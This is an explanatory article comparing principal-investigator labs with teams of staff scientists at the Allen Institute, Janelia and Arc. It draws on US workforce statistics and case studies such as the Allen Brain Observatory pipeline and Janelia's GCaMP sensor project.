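# Staff-Scientist Teams and Investigator-Led Labs in Research Institutes

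## What separates a lab led by a principal investigator from a team of staff scientists?

Most research institutes, like university science departments, consist of laboratories, each led by one scientist, the principal investigator, whose ideas guide its work. An institute can also hire professional scientists and engineers to work in teams under a manager on projects too large or too repetitive for a single lab, such as cataloguing the cell types of a whole mouse brain. How an institute divides its money between labs and staff teams affects what it can study, who gets the credit and who can make a career there.

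Three American biology institutes mix investigator-led labs with teams of staff scientists in different proportions. The Allen Institute in Seattle leans towards staff teams, while Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto keep more of their work in labs. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute in 2003 with $100 million, and its several hundred employees study the brain, cells and the immune system. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a medical research charity, opened Janelia in 2006. Several hundred people work there, chiefly on neuroscience and new ways of imaging living tissue. The scientists Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu founded Arc in 2021 with Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe. It began with about $650 million in pledges and now has a few hundred people working on the biology of complex diseases.

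People who study AI models face the same choice, especially in interpretability and evaluation. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, on defined tasks. Both involve a good deal of engineering as well as science, so how biology institutes employ their engineers is relevant to both fields.

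### Roles and structures

A principal investigator (PI) is a scientist who chooses a lab's questions, hires its members and answers for its results. Alexander Demkov, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, is one: he started a lab that works on, among other things, oxides on silicon for new kinds of computing. Most people in such labs are trainees, either PhD students or postdocs. A postdoc, in the definition that NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026) uses, holds a recent doctorate and a limited-term post, generally of no more than five to seven years, mainly for training under a senior scholar. (NCSES, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, is the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation, or NSF.)

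A staff scientist is a trained researcher who holds a continuing, non-training job and does not run an independent lab. Agham Posadas joined Demkov's lab as a postdoc in 2007, and his position became this kind of job within a couple of years. According to Physics Today's *Staff scientists in academia and government labs follow rewarding careers* (2022), he spends about 60% of his time managing the lab and the rest on his own research and mentoring students.

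Employers use the title "staff scientist" loosely. In 2023 the American Society for Cell Biology asked a panel whether a staff scientist is a permanent postdoc, a technical specialist or a miniature principal investigator (PI). The panel answered that it could be any of these, according to the society's *Demystifying the Staff Scientist Role in Academic Labs*. Archana Raja, a staff scientist at the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, spends half her time on visiting users and half on her own research group, as a PI would.

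A research engineer builds the instruments, software or infrastructure that research depends on. Ron Fox left graduate school with a master's degree because he missed writing software, and went to work at Michigan State University's cyclotron laboratory, which runs a particle accelerator. He writes code for the laboratory and its users, and he and his colleagues maintain more than 750,000 lines of it.

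The other terms describe ways of organising such people. A shared facility is a unit that provides a service, such as microscopy or scientific computing, to all of an institute's labs. A common example is a room of expensive microscopes that any lab can book, with a specialist on hand. The National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida provides this kind of service to outside scientists, who typically spend a week working beside a staff scientist.

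A pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps, each with its own staff and quality checks, that turns samples or model runs into comparable data. In a hospital blood laboratory, for example, one person logs the tube, another runs the analyser, and someone else checks the reading against a control, so a doctor can compare the thousandth patient's figures with the first's. The Allen Institute runs pipelines for brain tissue.

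At Janelia, a project team is a group of staff, led by a project scientist, that scales up a tool or dataset first tried in a lab. For example, if a lab invents a protein that glows when a nerve cell fires, a project team could make hundreds of variants, test them all the same way and send the best to other labs.

### Five points of comparison

| | Lab led by a PI | Team of staff scientists |
|---|---|---|
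| Who picks the question | The PI, within what funders will pay for | The institute's leaders or the team's manager |
| Who does the work | Mostly PhD students and postdocs | Career scientists, engineers and technicians |
| How long people stay | A few years | No fixed end, while the money lasts |
| What counts as success | Papers, and trainees who go on to good posts | Datasets, tools and machines that others use |
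| Who can stop a project | The PI, or a funder who declines to renew | A manager or director, who can move staff to other work |

Real jobs blur these distinctions, because hiring career staff does not by itself change who picks the question. Kris Hagel, a staff scientist at Texas A&M University's Cyclotron Institute, publishes original research, but his group leader sets its direction. Sinéad Griffin, a theorist at the Molecular Foundry, told Physics Today that the host laboratory and the US Department of Energy dictate what she works on. An institute that wants staff teams therefore has to hire people for the long term and also have them report to a manager who has been assigned a job, instead of to an investigator pursuing their own question. A PI who hires a staff scientist has done only the first of these.

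Trainees limit what a PI can take on. A student needs a thesis, so the project has to end within a few years, contain something new and belong recognisably to one person. Measuring ten thousand cells in exactly the same way makes a poor thesis project, however useful the result. Employers on the ASCB panel said they paid more for a staff scientist because they valued someone who could keep knowledge in the lab and take on projects whose scope or difficulty made them unsuitable for trainees.

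Short stays can also harm projects. In the policy memo *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia*, Thompson and Chapin (2022) describe promising projects that wither when the graduate student who wrote the code finishes the degree and leaves, and they blame thin academic support for maintaining software. By contrast, Fox has spent his whole career at the laboratory he joined after his master's, and Scott Hannahs has worked at the Florida magnet laboratory since 1993. But a continuing job is not guaranteed, and Posadas does not know whether his would survive if Demkov moved or retired.

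The two structures are hardest to compare on success, because scientists know how to judge a paper but often do not know how to judge a product. Sandra Bruce, a staff scientist who became associate director of the centre that runs the Texas Petawatt Laser, says one attraction of her job is freedom from "publish-or-perish"; she is responsible for making sure the machine runs. Fox says colleagues respect what he delivers, but experimental staff and administrators mostly do not understand what it takes to produce, which has made it hard to staff the programming group adequately. Some institutes avoid the problem by judging everyone by academic standards. The Molecular Foundry, for example, evaluates its staff scientists on their research records.

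A PI can stop a project at will, but doing so may ruin a student's thesis, which is a strong reason to carry on. A director of staff teams can end the work and keep the people, and Griffin describes that kind of pivoting as built into her job. The risk for staff teams is that the funder of the whole enterprise withdraws, whereas twenty PIs with separate grants will rarely all lose them in the same year. For example, NSF phased out its support for MIT's Francis Bitter Magnet Laboratory by 1995, and Hannahs, who worked there, moved to Florida to help set up its successor.

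### Why universities came to rely on students and postdocs

Universities exist partly to train people, so some reliance on trainees is natural. The present scale of that reliance owes much to how the US government came to fund research after the Second World War. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, published the plan that led to the National Science Foundation. According to Stephan (2013), in *The Endless Frontier*, the new funding agencies at first had to seek out proposals from professors and fellowship applications from students. By the 1960s universities were pressing the government for more money for research, faculty salaries, research assistants and overheads.

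A typical grant funds one PI's project for a fixed term, so PIs tend to hire people on fixed-term posts. Graduate students are also cheaper, and Thompson and Chapin estimate that one research scientist's salary would pay for two or three of them. They add that NSF reviewers score proposals partly on "broader impacts", where training students counts in a proposal's favour. A PI who asks for a career scientist therefore gets fewer people and, they argue, a weaker score, in a competition where small differences decide who gets money. They call this the "research scientist tax" and say that other agencies create similar incentives.

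When labs depend on trainees to do the research, more public funding brings in more trainees, many of whom then cannot find careers that use their skills. Sundquist and Matthews (2016), in *Staff scientists in the workforce*, describe this as a structural disequilibrium. These trainees came to wait in postdoc positions. The number of postdocs in the United States grew about fourfold between 1979 and 2019, much faster than the number of graduate students or faculty. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, trace the growing reliance on postdocs to the uncoordinated way the country funds science. When the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, doubled in the early 2000s, both the demand for postdocs and the supply rose, and their employment conditions got worse.

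According to *From goal to outcome*, a long-run study of biomedical careers, the number of life-science PhDs working in the United States grew fourfold over about fifty years, with no matching growth in faculty posts. Industry absorbed much of the difference. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) blamed this gap on a long-held assumption that biomedical science would keep growing rapidly forever.

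The argument that trainees cost less than staff scientists is weaker than it looks to a PI who compares only salaries. Sundquist and Matthews point out that tuition, training and the cost of replacing people who leave also count. PIs had settled on trainees, but in 2016 Sundquist and Matthews knew of no rigorous, systematic comparison of the costs and benefits of different ways to staff a lab.

### The numbers in the United States

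Every year, NCSES counts the doctoral students, postdocs and nonfaculty researchers at American universities. Nonfaculty researchers hold a doctorate, work mainly on research, and are neither postdocs nor faculty, so they are the closest official category to staff scientists. The figures below cover science, engineering and health.

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 | Change, 2017–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
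| Doctoral students | 270,525 | 283,335 | 312,148 | +15% |
| Postdocs | 64,733 | 65,681 | 69,877 | +8% |
| Nonfaculty researchers | 28,180 | 29,661 | 35,142 | +25% |

In 2024, American universities had about two postdocs and nine doctoral students for each staff researcher, but staff researchers have been the fastest-growing of the three groups since 2017. Longer trends cannot be measured reliably because NCSES changed how it collected the data in 2010 and again in 2017. The number of nonfaculty researchers rose from 14,059 in 2009 to 21,345 in 2010, and NCSES cannot tell how much of that increase was real.

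The number of staff researchers has grown much less in biology, the field of all three institutes. NCSES's *Distribution of doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers across science, engineering, and health fields* gives 8,203 in 2017, 8,187 in 2021 and 8,795 in 2024, though the field's boundaries changed in 2020. ASCB's panel report said that the growth of staff scientists had lagged far behind that of students and postdocs. That was fair for biology up to 2021, the last year of data it used, but it does not hold for American science as a whole since 2017. Clinical medicine accounts for nearly a third of the new posts.

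The balance between staff researchers and trainees also varies widely by field. According to NCSES's *Distribution of graduate students, postdoctoral appointees, and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers*, the earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences had more staff researchers (2,253) than postdocs (2,043) in 2024. Computer and information sciences had 653 staff researchers and 24,010 doctoral students, or about one to 37. One plausible reason is that ships, observatories and long climate records need permanent staff, while a computer science student can often start with a laptop and shared server access. High industry salaries for software work probably matter too.

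All of these counts are rough and probably low. RTI International's *Nonfaculty Researcher Methodological Study Report* (2022), written for NSF, found that universities apply the definition differently. Some leave out anyone with a title such as "research professor" because the rules exclude faculty, while others include them. In a 2012 follow-up, nearly 60% of the responding schools that had reported no nonfaculty researchers said they probably did have some.

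The doctorate requirement also leaves out people like Fox. NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions* covers more people, including 414,120 technicians and 394,534 researchers in the 2024 fiscal year, but it does not separate students from career staff, so it can't be used to count research engineers. The annual census covers only universities that award research degrees and their affiliated centres, so it excludes free-standing institutes such as the Allen Institute.

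## How does the Allen Institute turn staff work into standard datasets?

The Allen Institute's clearest example of a pipeline is the Allen Brain Observatory, a programme that records the activity of neurons (nerve cells) in awake mice. In many earlier studies of vision, experimenters looked at one part of the brain at a time and adjusted the images to suit each neuron, so the results are difficult to combine. The Observatory's staff show every mouse the same images, use the same procedure to record from several brain areas, and publish the recordings for anyone to analyse.

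Christof Koch, then the institute's chief scientific officer, set out the plan in *Exploring cortex in a high-throughput manner by building brain observatories* (2014). The institute had spent ten years making brain atlases, which show where genes are active and how regions connect. It now had a ten-year programme to catalogue the cell types in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and build "brain observatories" that would record neurons while mice behaved.

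### One mouse's path through the pipeline

The process starts with a mouse whose genes make one population of neurons glow when they are active. Staff use a common set of these genetic lines, each of which labels different cells, often in a single layer of the cortex. A surgeon fits a glass window over the visual part of the cortex and attaches a small plate that will hold the mouse's head still. The schedule in *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex* (Koch, 2016) allows two weeks for recovery.

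Next, staff map the mouse's visual areas by intrinsic imaging, in which a camera detects the small changes in reflected light that accompany brain activity. Each mouse needs its own map. Waters, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured 11 visual areas at the institute and found that their sizes and positions differ from mouse to mouse, even after allowing for measurement error (*Biological variation in the sizes, shapes and locations of visual cortical areas*). Without an individual map, a microscope operator could aim at one area and record from its neighbour.

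The mouse then gets used to the equipment, a step that staff call habituation. A holder keeps its head still while it stands on a rotating disc, where it can run or rest. A two-photon microscope, which uses a laser to light up labelled cells below the surface, films a patch of cortex while the mouse watches a screen with no task to perform. Over three one-hour sessions, the screen shows moving and still stripes, scattered dots, photographs and film clips, including one from *Touch of Evil*. Blank periods show what the neurons do without a picture.

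After the last session, a machine images the whole brain slice by slice. Software aligns the images with the Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework, a standard three-dimensional map, so that researchers can compare recording positions across mice.

Finally, staff check the quality of the data and release what passes. For each session, users get one file with the neurons' activity, the images on the screen at each moment, the mouse's running speed and its pupil measurements. De Vries, Siegle and colleagues explain in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (2023) that they also published the raw films. A table of summary results would have limited users to the measurements the institute had chosen, and few labs could have processed the raw films themselves.

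The work required scientists from several disciplines, hardware and software engineers, research associates and project managers. In 2025, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, a newer division of the Allen Institute, had a research operations department with teams for surgery, behaviour, imaging and histology (the study of tissue). These teams closely match the steps of the pipeline, so the table below pairs them.

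| Step | Staff | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Surgery team | The age of the mice and the set of genetic lines |
| Mapping the visual areas | Imaging team | The mapping method, which staff repeat for every mouse |
| Habituation | Behaviour team | The disc and the head holder |
| Recording | Imaging team | The images, the length of the sessions and the microscope design |
| Slicing the brain | Histology team | The imaging method |
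| Lining up with the standard map | Software engineers, using a map drawn by neuroanatomists | The map |
| Checks and release | Scientists, software engineers and project managers | The file format and the central database |

Staff vary the brain area, the depth in the cortex and the type of cell they record from. They don't control the mouse's running, but they measure it. They keep everything else constant, so a difference between two sets of recordings is more likely to come from the neurons than from the habits of the person who ran the experiment.

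### The map that makes recordings comparable

The Common Coordinate Framework took a large team years to build. *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes its third version, which is based on the brains of 1,675 young adult mice because a map based on one brain would include that animal's peculiarities.

The team's software stretched the images of each brain to fit a draft template, then averaged them. It also calculated the average amount of stretching and applied the reverse to the draft, so that the result would not keep the shape of whichever brain came first. The software repeated this until the template stopped changing much, first at a coarse resolution and then at finer ones. The final template has about 506 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 10 micrometres across. Some features are clearer in it than in any single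 brain, such as the patches of cortex that each receive signals from one whisker.

People then had to label the template by hand. Neuroanatomists marked the edges of each structure at regular intervals in three planes, using five kinds of reference data, including tissue stains and maps of gene activity. Specialist illustrators filled in the gaps and smoothed the shapes, which saved the neuroanatomists' time for judgements only they could make. The neuroanatomists checked the illustrators' work, and proof-reading then removed gaps and overlaps until every voxel belonged to exactly one structure.

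Lydia Ng, then a senior director of technology at the institute, compared the framework to the reference genome, the standard DNA sequence that geneticists use for comparison. GeekWire reported her saying that manual curation could not keep up with the incoming data. *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* (2023) describes the framework as the main spatial reference for mouse data in both that American project and EBRAINS, the European infrastructure for brain research.

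Errors in a shared map also affect everyone who uses it. *DeMBA* (2025), an atlas of the developing mouse brain, cites research suggesting that the template is somewhat compressed from front to back. The Allen Institute has continued to revise the labels, and a 2022 edition added detail in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the olfactory bulb, which handles smell.

### What a hundred people produced

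In May 2016 the Allen Institute for Brain Science, the Allen Institute's original division, had 310 staff and a total budget of $75 million, or about $240,000 per employee. About 100 of them worked on the Observatory. According to Koch, the first release covered 25 mice, 53 surgeries, 133 imaging sessions and 353 recording sessions. There were fewer mice than surgeries, probably because many animals had failed a check or had not finished the process.

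A hundred people produced data from only 25 mice, but they were building the pipeline at the same time. The survey published in 2020 covered nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice. The full imaging dataset now has over 63,000 neurons from six areas and four layers of the cortex and 14 genetic lines.

In October 2019 the institute released a second dataset, made with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that pick up electrical signals directly. It has over 40,000 units (signals that probably each come from one neuron) in more than 14 brain regions. De Vries and colleagues warn that a naive comparison of the same visual areas in the two datasets shows substantial differences, which come from the recording methods and data processing. Standard procedures allow comparisons between mice, but they don't remove these differences between instruments.

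By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused the two datasets, with first authors at 50 institutions. Some answered questions the staff had never considered. Every Neuropixels probe aimed at the visual cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, also passed through the hippocampus. At least three papers used those extra recordings, and one found hippocampal neurons that respond to particular moments in a film. *HIPPIE*, an August 2026 paper on a machine-learning model for analysing recordings of neurons, also used the probe data.

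De Vries and colleagues interviewed eight scientists who had published from the data. Common complaints were slow downloads, unclear processing steps and a change of file format that broke older software. Institute staff usually fixed these problems when users contacted them, so a public dataset needs people to look after it once the experiments are over. The staff also regret not giving the first releases permanent identifiers, which would have made reuse easier to trace.

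### Managing to a deadline

The institute learned this way of working on its first project, an atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain, which Paul Allen's founding gift was meant to fund over three years. According to Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen's Vision for Brain Science*, the original idea was to pay a consortium of university centres, but Allen rejected it because he thought work from several sites would be too hard to combine. The founding director left within the first year, and Allan Jones, who had managed projects at the drug company Merck, took charge of operations and later became chief executive.

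To deliver the first tenth of the map by its December 2004 deadline, the team first had to write standard procedures, set up robots and build databases. A hard disk failed and the software developers caught flu, but the team met the deadline after several all-night sessions. The institute's scientific advisory board still doubted that the team could finish the map in 2006, so Jones took the board through the timetable step by step. The team finished on time. Jones told Xconomy that the first 10% was the hardest because after that the team was scaling up processes it already had.

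Scaling up is much harder when the samples change. Carol Thompson, who became the institute's first program manager in 2007, told the writer Cailey Bromer about an atlas of the developing mouse brain that was meant to be a quick interim project. The staff expected their existing methods to work, but they had to rework the staining procedure for each of seven ages, and the project took much longer than planned.

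Work on the human brain required even bigger changes. Half a human brain is too big to fit on a standard microscope slide, so staff needed larger slides and new scanners. Good tissue was also scarce, so they replaced their gene-by-gene method with one that gets more information from each sample.

Thompson borrowed ideas from program managers at drug companies, but found her own targets vaguer than theirs because she was working towards scientific milestones instead of profit. The job has since become a profession at the Allen Institute, whose brain science division had a project management team of 11 by June 2026, with graded titles up to director. The team tracks milestones and budgets, maintains the database of standard procedures, designs dashboards that show how much data the division is producing, and helps scientists write funding proposals. In a university lab, most of this work falls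 to the PI or doesn't get done.

Since 2004, the institute has also put data online once they pass quality checks, without waiting for its own papers, which sometimes come several years later. The Observatory's first imaging data came out in July 2016, more than three years before the main survey paper. Outside researchers can therefore publish first. One group posted a comparison with the Neuropixels data less than a month after their release.

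Thompson says the institute can share its data early because it does not rely only on standard federal grants. A postdoc who needs a first-author paper to get a job has much more to lose by doing so. Sharing data early depends on how staff are paid and judged, as well as on goodwill.

### The argument for large teams

In *Big Science, Team Science, and Open Science for Neuroscience* (2016), Koch and Jones compared the institute's organisation to that of large physics projects and called it "an experiment in the sociology of neuroscience". They argued that a professor working with only a student and a postdoc cannot master anything as complex as the genome or the brain. According to GeekWire, they wrote that a good team needs to agree on specific goals, make decisions openly, share credit as widely as possible and keep talking. They also wanted every paper to include its complete analysis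 code.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because physicists at the Large Hadron Collider knew they were looking for the Higgs boson, while neuroscientists have no similar target. Koch, Svoboda and colleagues later acknowledged in *Next-generation brain observatories* (2022) that single, precisely defined goals are more elusive in neuroscience.

Koch and colleagues also want large shared observatories because recording equipment is becoming too complicated and expensive for individual labs, and because turnover in academic labs makes careful record-keeping and quality control difficult. They want observatories to work alongside investigators, who would supply new ideas, try out prototype experiments and follow up the results.

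This claim is more modest than the one from 2016, and the Observatory's record supports it better. A survey is valuable because many people can use it to ask different questions, so they do not need to agree on a single one. The reuse of the Observatory's data shows that staff teams can produce surveys that others want. It is much weaker evidence on whether a large team is the best way to find a new explanation.

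The Allen Institute for Cell Science, another division, which opened in 2014, has gone further in organising everyone around one goal. All 70 people there studied how whole human cells are organised and how they change from one state to another. They worked full-time in one building, in seven sub-teams, on activities planned in advance. Tompa interviewed two of the institute's team directors, Susanne Rafelski and Graham Johnson, for *Not just a cog*. Rafelski said the teams' structure has to change as a project matures, because small teams work differently from large ones.

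Johnson said so many people are useful, for example, in studying mutations with subtle effects. An ordinary lab can spot the effect if a mutation kills a cell or badly deforms it, but researchers may need to look at tens of thousands of cells, all imaged in the same way, to see a subtle one.

Both directors had come from academia, and Rafelski gave up her own lab, a move she compared to leaving a small, agile sailboat for a cruise ship. She acknowledges that the institute takes a major risk by concentrating all its resources on one effort. Some job candidates were also afraid of becoming cogs in a machine. Tompa was a science writer at the institute, so the interview is more positive than an outsider's might have been.

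### Early doubts

Many scientists were suspicious of the Allen Institute when it opened. They asked why Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, was putting so much money into a new institute instead of an existing centre. They also wondered how useful the data would be, how open the institute would be, and whether Allen hoped to own the next big Alzheimer's drug.

The institute worked largely on its own early on, partly because of its deadlines. "We needed to deliver," Jones told Xconomy. Later, he said, the reaction at conferences changed from "who are these guys?" to "we love your data".

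Releasing the data for free settled the questions about openness and usefulness, but not whether $100 million would have achieved more at an existing university centre. Allen chose a single site, reasoning that coordination between sites would be too difficult. The atlas was delivered on time, but nobody tried the alternative.

The institute also had trouble fitting in some of the people it wanted to hire. Academic scientists often enjoy exploring their own ideas and getting recognition for their papers, and big data projects offer less of both. Jones therefore looked for talented people who were willing to be team players. That limits hiring, so the institute has also made room for scientists who want to pursue their own discoveries.

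### Investigators, engineers and outside scientists

After Koch joined as chief scientific officer, the institute wanted to make its own discoveries as well as supply data to others, and hired many investigators. Thompson described the result as an "industry-style half", which scales up established methods, and a "research-driven half", which resembles an academic department. The investigators do not have to raise their own funding, although the institute encourages them to. In return, they must fit their research into its larger goals. Their work helps determine which pipelines the industry-style half builds next, and sometimes they develop the pipelines themselves.

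The Observatory involved both staff scientists and investigators. Michael Buice, one of the scientists behind its imaging survey, had the title of associate investigator, according to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*. He said the goal was to learn how the cortex computes, using vision as the example, so the survey had a scientific question behind it even though it tested no single hypothesis.

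At Neural Dynamics, some groups study questions, such as how the brain switches between tasks, and others develop methods. An engineering group called SIPE designs, builds and maintains instruments, software and pipelines for the whole Allen Institute. Engineers who serve every division are less affected when one project ends, and they can reuse what they build. But they also get more requests, so someone has to decide which come first.

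OpenScope is the biggest departure from the original model because it gives outsiders some say over the questions. Scientists anywhere can propose an experiment, much as astronomers apply for telescope time. Reviewers choose among the proposals without knowing who wrote them, the institute's staff run the chosen experiments, and everyone can use the data. The NIH has funded the programme through its BRAIN Initiative. A theorist can therefore test an idea without setting up a lab, while the staff keep control of the procedures.

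A shared facility has to decide how much outsiders may change its experiments. Koch and colleagues point out that it loses its economies of scale if it accepts any species, behaviour or measurement, but interests few researchers if it allows only one standard experiment. They propose two kinds of project. A small team could test a focused idea with behavioural tasks that the staff already run. A larger group could develop a new task, try it out and hand it over to the facility for a brain-wide survey, and later users could take up that task for small projects.

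The Allen Institute has also changed what it studies. Rui Costa, who became its chief executive in December 2021, told GeekWire in 2022 that its divisions last about 15 years before the institute moves to a new question. MindScope, which ran the Observatory's surveys, was one of six divisions at the time. By June 2026 the institute no longer listed it, but OpenScope had continued at Neural Dynamics.

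## How do Janelia and Arc combine investigators' labs with staff teams?

The Allen Institute started with staff teams and added investigators later. Janelia's founders planned a campus of very small labs, then added staff teams when the labs could not scale up the tools they had invented. Arc, founded 15 years after Janelia opened, planned for labs and staff teams from the start.

### Why Janelia's labs are so small

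In 2001 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) was funding about 300 scientists at universities and research institutes and considering funding 60 more. It decided to build Janelia instead, as Rubin and O'Shea (2019) explain in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*. Gerald Rubin, a biologist, was Janelia's first director, and Erin O'Shea is HHMI's president.

Rubin thought American research funding had become too conservative. Some problems in biology need people from several disciplines to work together for 15 or 20 years, and no government grant lasts that long. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, HHMI spent $500 million on the campus and gave it $80 million a year at first. Rubin told the magazine that his nightmare was to hear, 20 years later, that HHMI had created another Whitehead or Salk Institute. He admired both American biology institutes, but HHMI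 could already fund scientists there.

Rubin took Janelia's design from two older laboratories, Bell Labs and the Medical Research Council (MRC) Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. "Every idea we have here, I can tell you who we stole it from," he said. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor and the laser, and researchers at the MRC laboratory worked out the structure of DNA. Both laboratories had small groups, leaders who did experiments themselves, internal funding and good shared equipment. Few of their scientists had tenure, and turnover was high.

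Janelia limited its groups to six people. Rubin said sociologists had shown that people have meaningful interactions with at most about 20 others, so members of a 20-person lab have little time for anyone outside it. He argued that a lab of five lacks many of the skills it needs, so its members have to talk to other labs.

Small groups also let leaders keep doing experiments themselves. HHMI surveyed the university scientists it funded and found that most of those who ran a lab no longer had time for experiments of their own. Janelia's group leaders do not teach or write grant applications, and because they supervise only a few people, they can keep up with everyone's work.

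The labs can be small because specialist teams elsewhere on the campus build instruments, write software, breed animals, grow cells and run electron microscopes for any lab that asks. Rubin and O'Shea estimate that this support makes a group leader with two lab members as capable as a typical academic group of five. In June 2026 Janelia listed 20 support teams and 49 labs. Group leaders therefore depend on many people they do not hire or manage.

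### Money and terms

Janelia pays for all its research and does not let its scientists apply for outside grants. Early group leaders each received about $1 million a year. According to *HHMI's Janelia Farm Sets Scientific Focus*, an article in the chemistry news magazine C&EN, Janelia originally planned to judge them internally on qualities such as originality and collegiality, not on how many papers they published.

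In exchange, group leaders gave up job security. The first ones had renewable five-year appointments. By 2019 a scientist starting a first lab got five years and funding for two lab members. Those who passed a review got another five years and a larger group. After those ten years they could compete for a "transfer ticket", which let them keep their HHMI funding at another institution. Those who did not pass the ten-year review received about $1.5 million to cover two years of transition. Senior group leaders, about a third of the total, had seven-year terms that could be renewed once.

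More recently, Janelia has advertised terms of up to ten years, with a review at five years. Group leaders can have two paid scientists for the first five years and four after that. Rubin compared the approach to venture capital because Janelia bets heavily on a person for a limited time. He did not recommend it to Harvard, which has to teach, depends on short government grants and awards tenure.

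Rubin and O'Shea also count Janelia's distance from universities as an advantage. The campus is 55 kilometres from Washington, DC, and they think this insulates it from the dominant academic culture. Conferences and visiting scientists make up for some of the isolation. The cafeteria is modelled on the canteen at the MRC laboratory, where people felt free to sit with strangers.

### Most of Janelia's scientists were staff

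Janelia described itself in 2019 as a community of small labs, but it had more staff than trainees. It had more than 350 scientists, and 190 people worked in its 41 labs. The labs had about 95 postdocs, 76 scientific staff and 19 PhD students.

These figures imply that between a third and a half of Janelia's scientists worked outside its labs, in project teams and support teams. If the 190 include the 41 group leaders, about 160 of the 350 scientists worked outside the labs, or 46%. If they don't, the number falls to about 119, or 34%. The lower figure is more likely, because the percentages for postdocs, staff and students add up to 100 without the leaders.

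Almost everyone outside the labs was on the scientific staff. Including the 76 staff inside the labs, Janelia had roughly 195 to 236 scientific staff, more than half of all its scientists and at least twice the number of postdocs. American universities, by contrast, have about two postdocs for each staff researcher. The comparison is loose because Janelia's scientific staff may include people without doctorates, whom the national count leaves out.

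Janelia has grown less since then than its leaders intended. They planned to go from roughly 45 group leaders to 60, but Janelia had 49 labs in June 2026. An undated Janelia flyer lists about 600 employees and an operating budget of $130 million a year. The employee count includes people who do no research, such as facilities and administrative staff.

### Project teams

Janelia's founders assumed that putting toolmakers next to the biologists who needed their tools would speed up invention, and Rubin and O'Shea say it did. They also found that small labs often could not scale up their inventions. A group of five would have to give up most of its other research to turn a new sensor into a tool others could rely on.

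Janelia's solution was the project team, which has its own managers and a different mix of staff. Janelia says each project starts from a discovery and a proof that the technique is feasible, made either in one of its labs or through its visiting scientist programme. Several labs must also want the result. Janelia then funds a Small Project for up to three years. Some later become Large Projects. For example, MouseLight, which traces the paths of individual neurons through the mouse brain, remained small while staff improved the microscope and the data pipeline, and then expanded.

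Project scientists carry out the plan and supervise the researchers who do the experiments. A steering committee, which includes heads of Janelia's labs, helps set the scientific direction. Janelia compares it to a company's board of directors and scientific advisory committee combined. Lab heads on the committee also contribute labour, and their postdocs or other staff often work directly on the project. In January 2026 a senior director, Wyatt Korff, oversaw all the project teams, and another manager oversaw the support teams.

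This gives investigators a say in the work without making them run it. People who will use a tool have good reason to notice its flaws, and a full-time project scientist has time to fix them. However, lab heads may steer a team towards what their own labs need. Janelia reduces that risk internally by requiring that several labs want a project, but outside scientists may not want the same thing.

### GCaMP, from a lab to thousands of users

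Janelia's best-known example is GCaMP, a family of proteins that glow more brightly when they bind calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. The light is an indirect measure of the electrical signal, and calcium rises and falls more slowly than that signal, but the light can show the activity of many cells at once.

Loren Looger's lab at Janelia developed the calcium sensor GCaMP3, which became the starting point for a project team named GENIE. The team was mostly protein engineers and people who ran large numbers of standard tests, while most of the sensors' intended users were neuroscientists, with very different skills. A permanent team becomes more efficient over time because it can test each new variant with the same equipment and procedures.

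Janelia's scientists deposited the DNA with Addgene, a non-profit that stores plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry genes) and sends them to other labs. By early 2019 Addgene had distributed more than 4,800 GCaMP plasmids from Janelia, and the three main GCaMP papers had more than 3,600 citations. The Allen Brain Observatory's imaging mice carry GCaMP6, a later version from the GENIE team. Janelia's staff had already improved the sensor, so the Allen Institute's staff could concentrate on recording from neurons.

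These figures show that many people wanted the sensors, but not how far Looger's lab would have got alone, because Janelia did not also try the project without a team. Rubin and O'Shea, describing their own institution, argue that project teams had a disproportionate impact because their tools and data speed up work in hundreds of other labs. Their other main example is FlyEM, the team that maps the wiring of the fly brain.

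Janelia's labs also still work on sensors. In January 2026, HHMI reported that two group leaders, Alison Tebo and Srinivas Turaga, were building AI models to speed up the development of sensors for processes inside living cells. If the models work, they could reduce how many variants researchers have to make and test by hand.

### The drift back to ordinary academic life

The abstract of Rubin (2006), *Janelia Farm*, describes Janelia as an experiment in "the social engineering of research communities". In 2019, Rubin and O'Shea reported that the experiment needed constant maintenance. They wrote that without pressure from management, Janelia drifted slowly towards a more conventional environment, in which people took fewer risks and concentrated on keeping successful programmes going and recording their individual achievements.

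Incentives explain much of this. Nearly all of Janelia's scientists eventually take jobs elsewhere, and other employers look for papers with the applicant as first or last author. Scientists who have helped build a successful field also have good reasons to stay in it. Rubin and O'Shea found that they generally could not change people's working styles after hiring them, so they tried to recruit only those who already preferred to collaborate. They also considered collaboration in performance reviews.

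Their most radical measure was to limit Janelia's work on each research area to 15 years. A new area, chosen by open competition, would start every five years. By the end of the 15 years, other funders would be interested and universities could take over if Janelia had succeeded, and if it had failed, it would have tried for long enough. Rubin and O'Shea said it was impossible to recognise the right moment to stop as it happened, so they preferred to set a date in advance.

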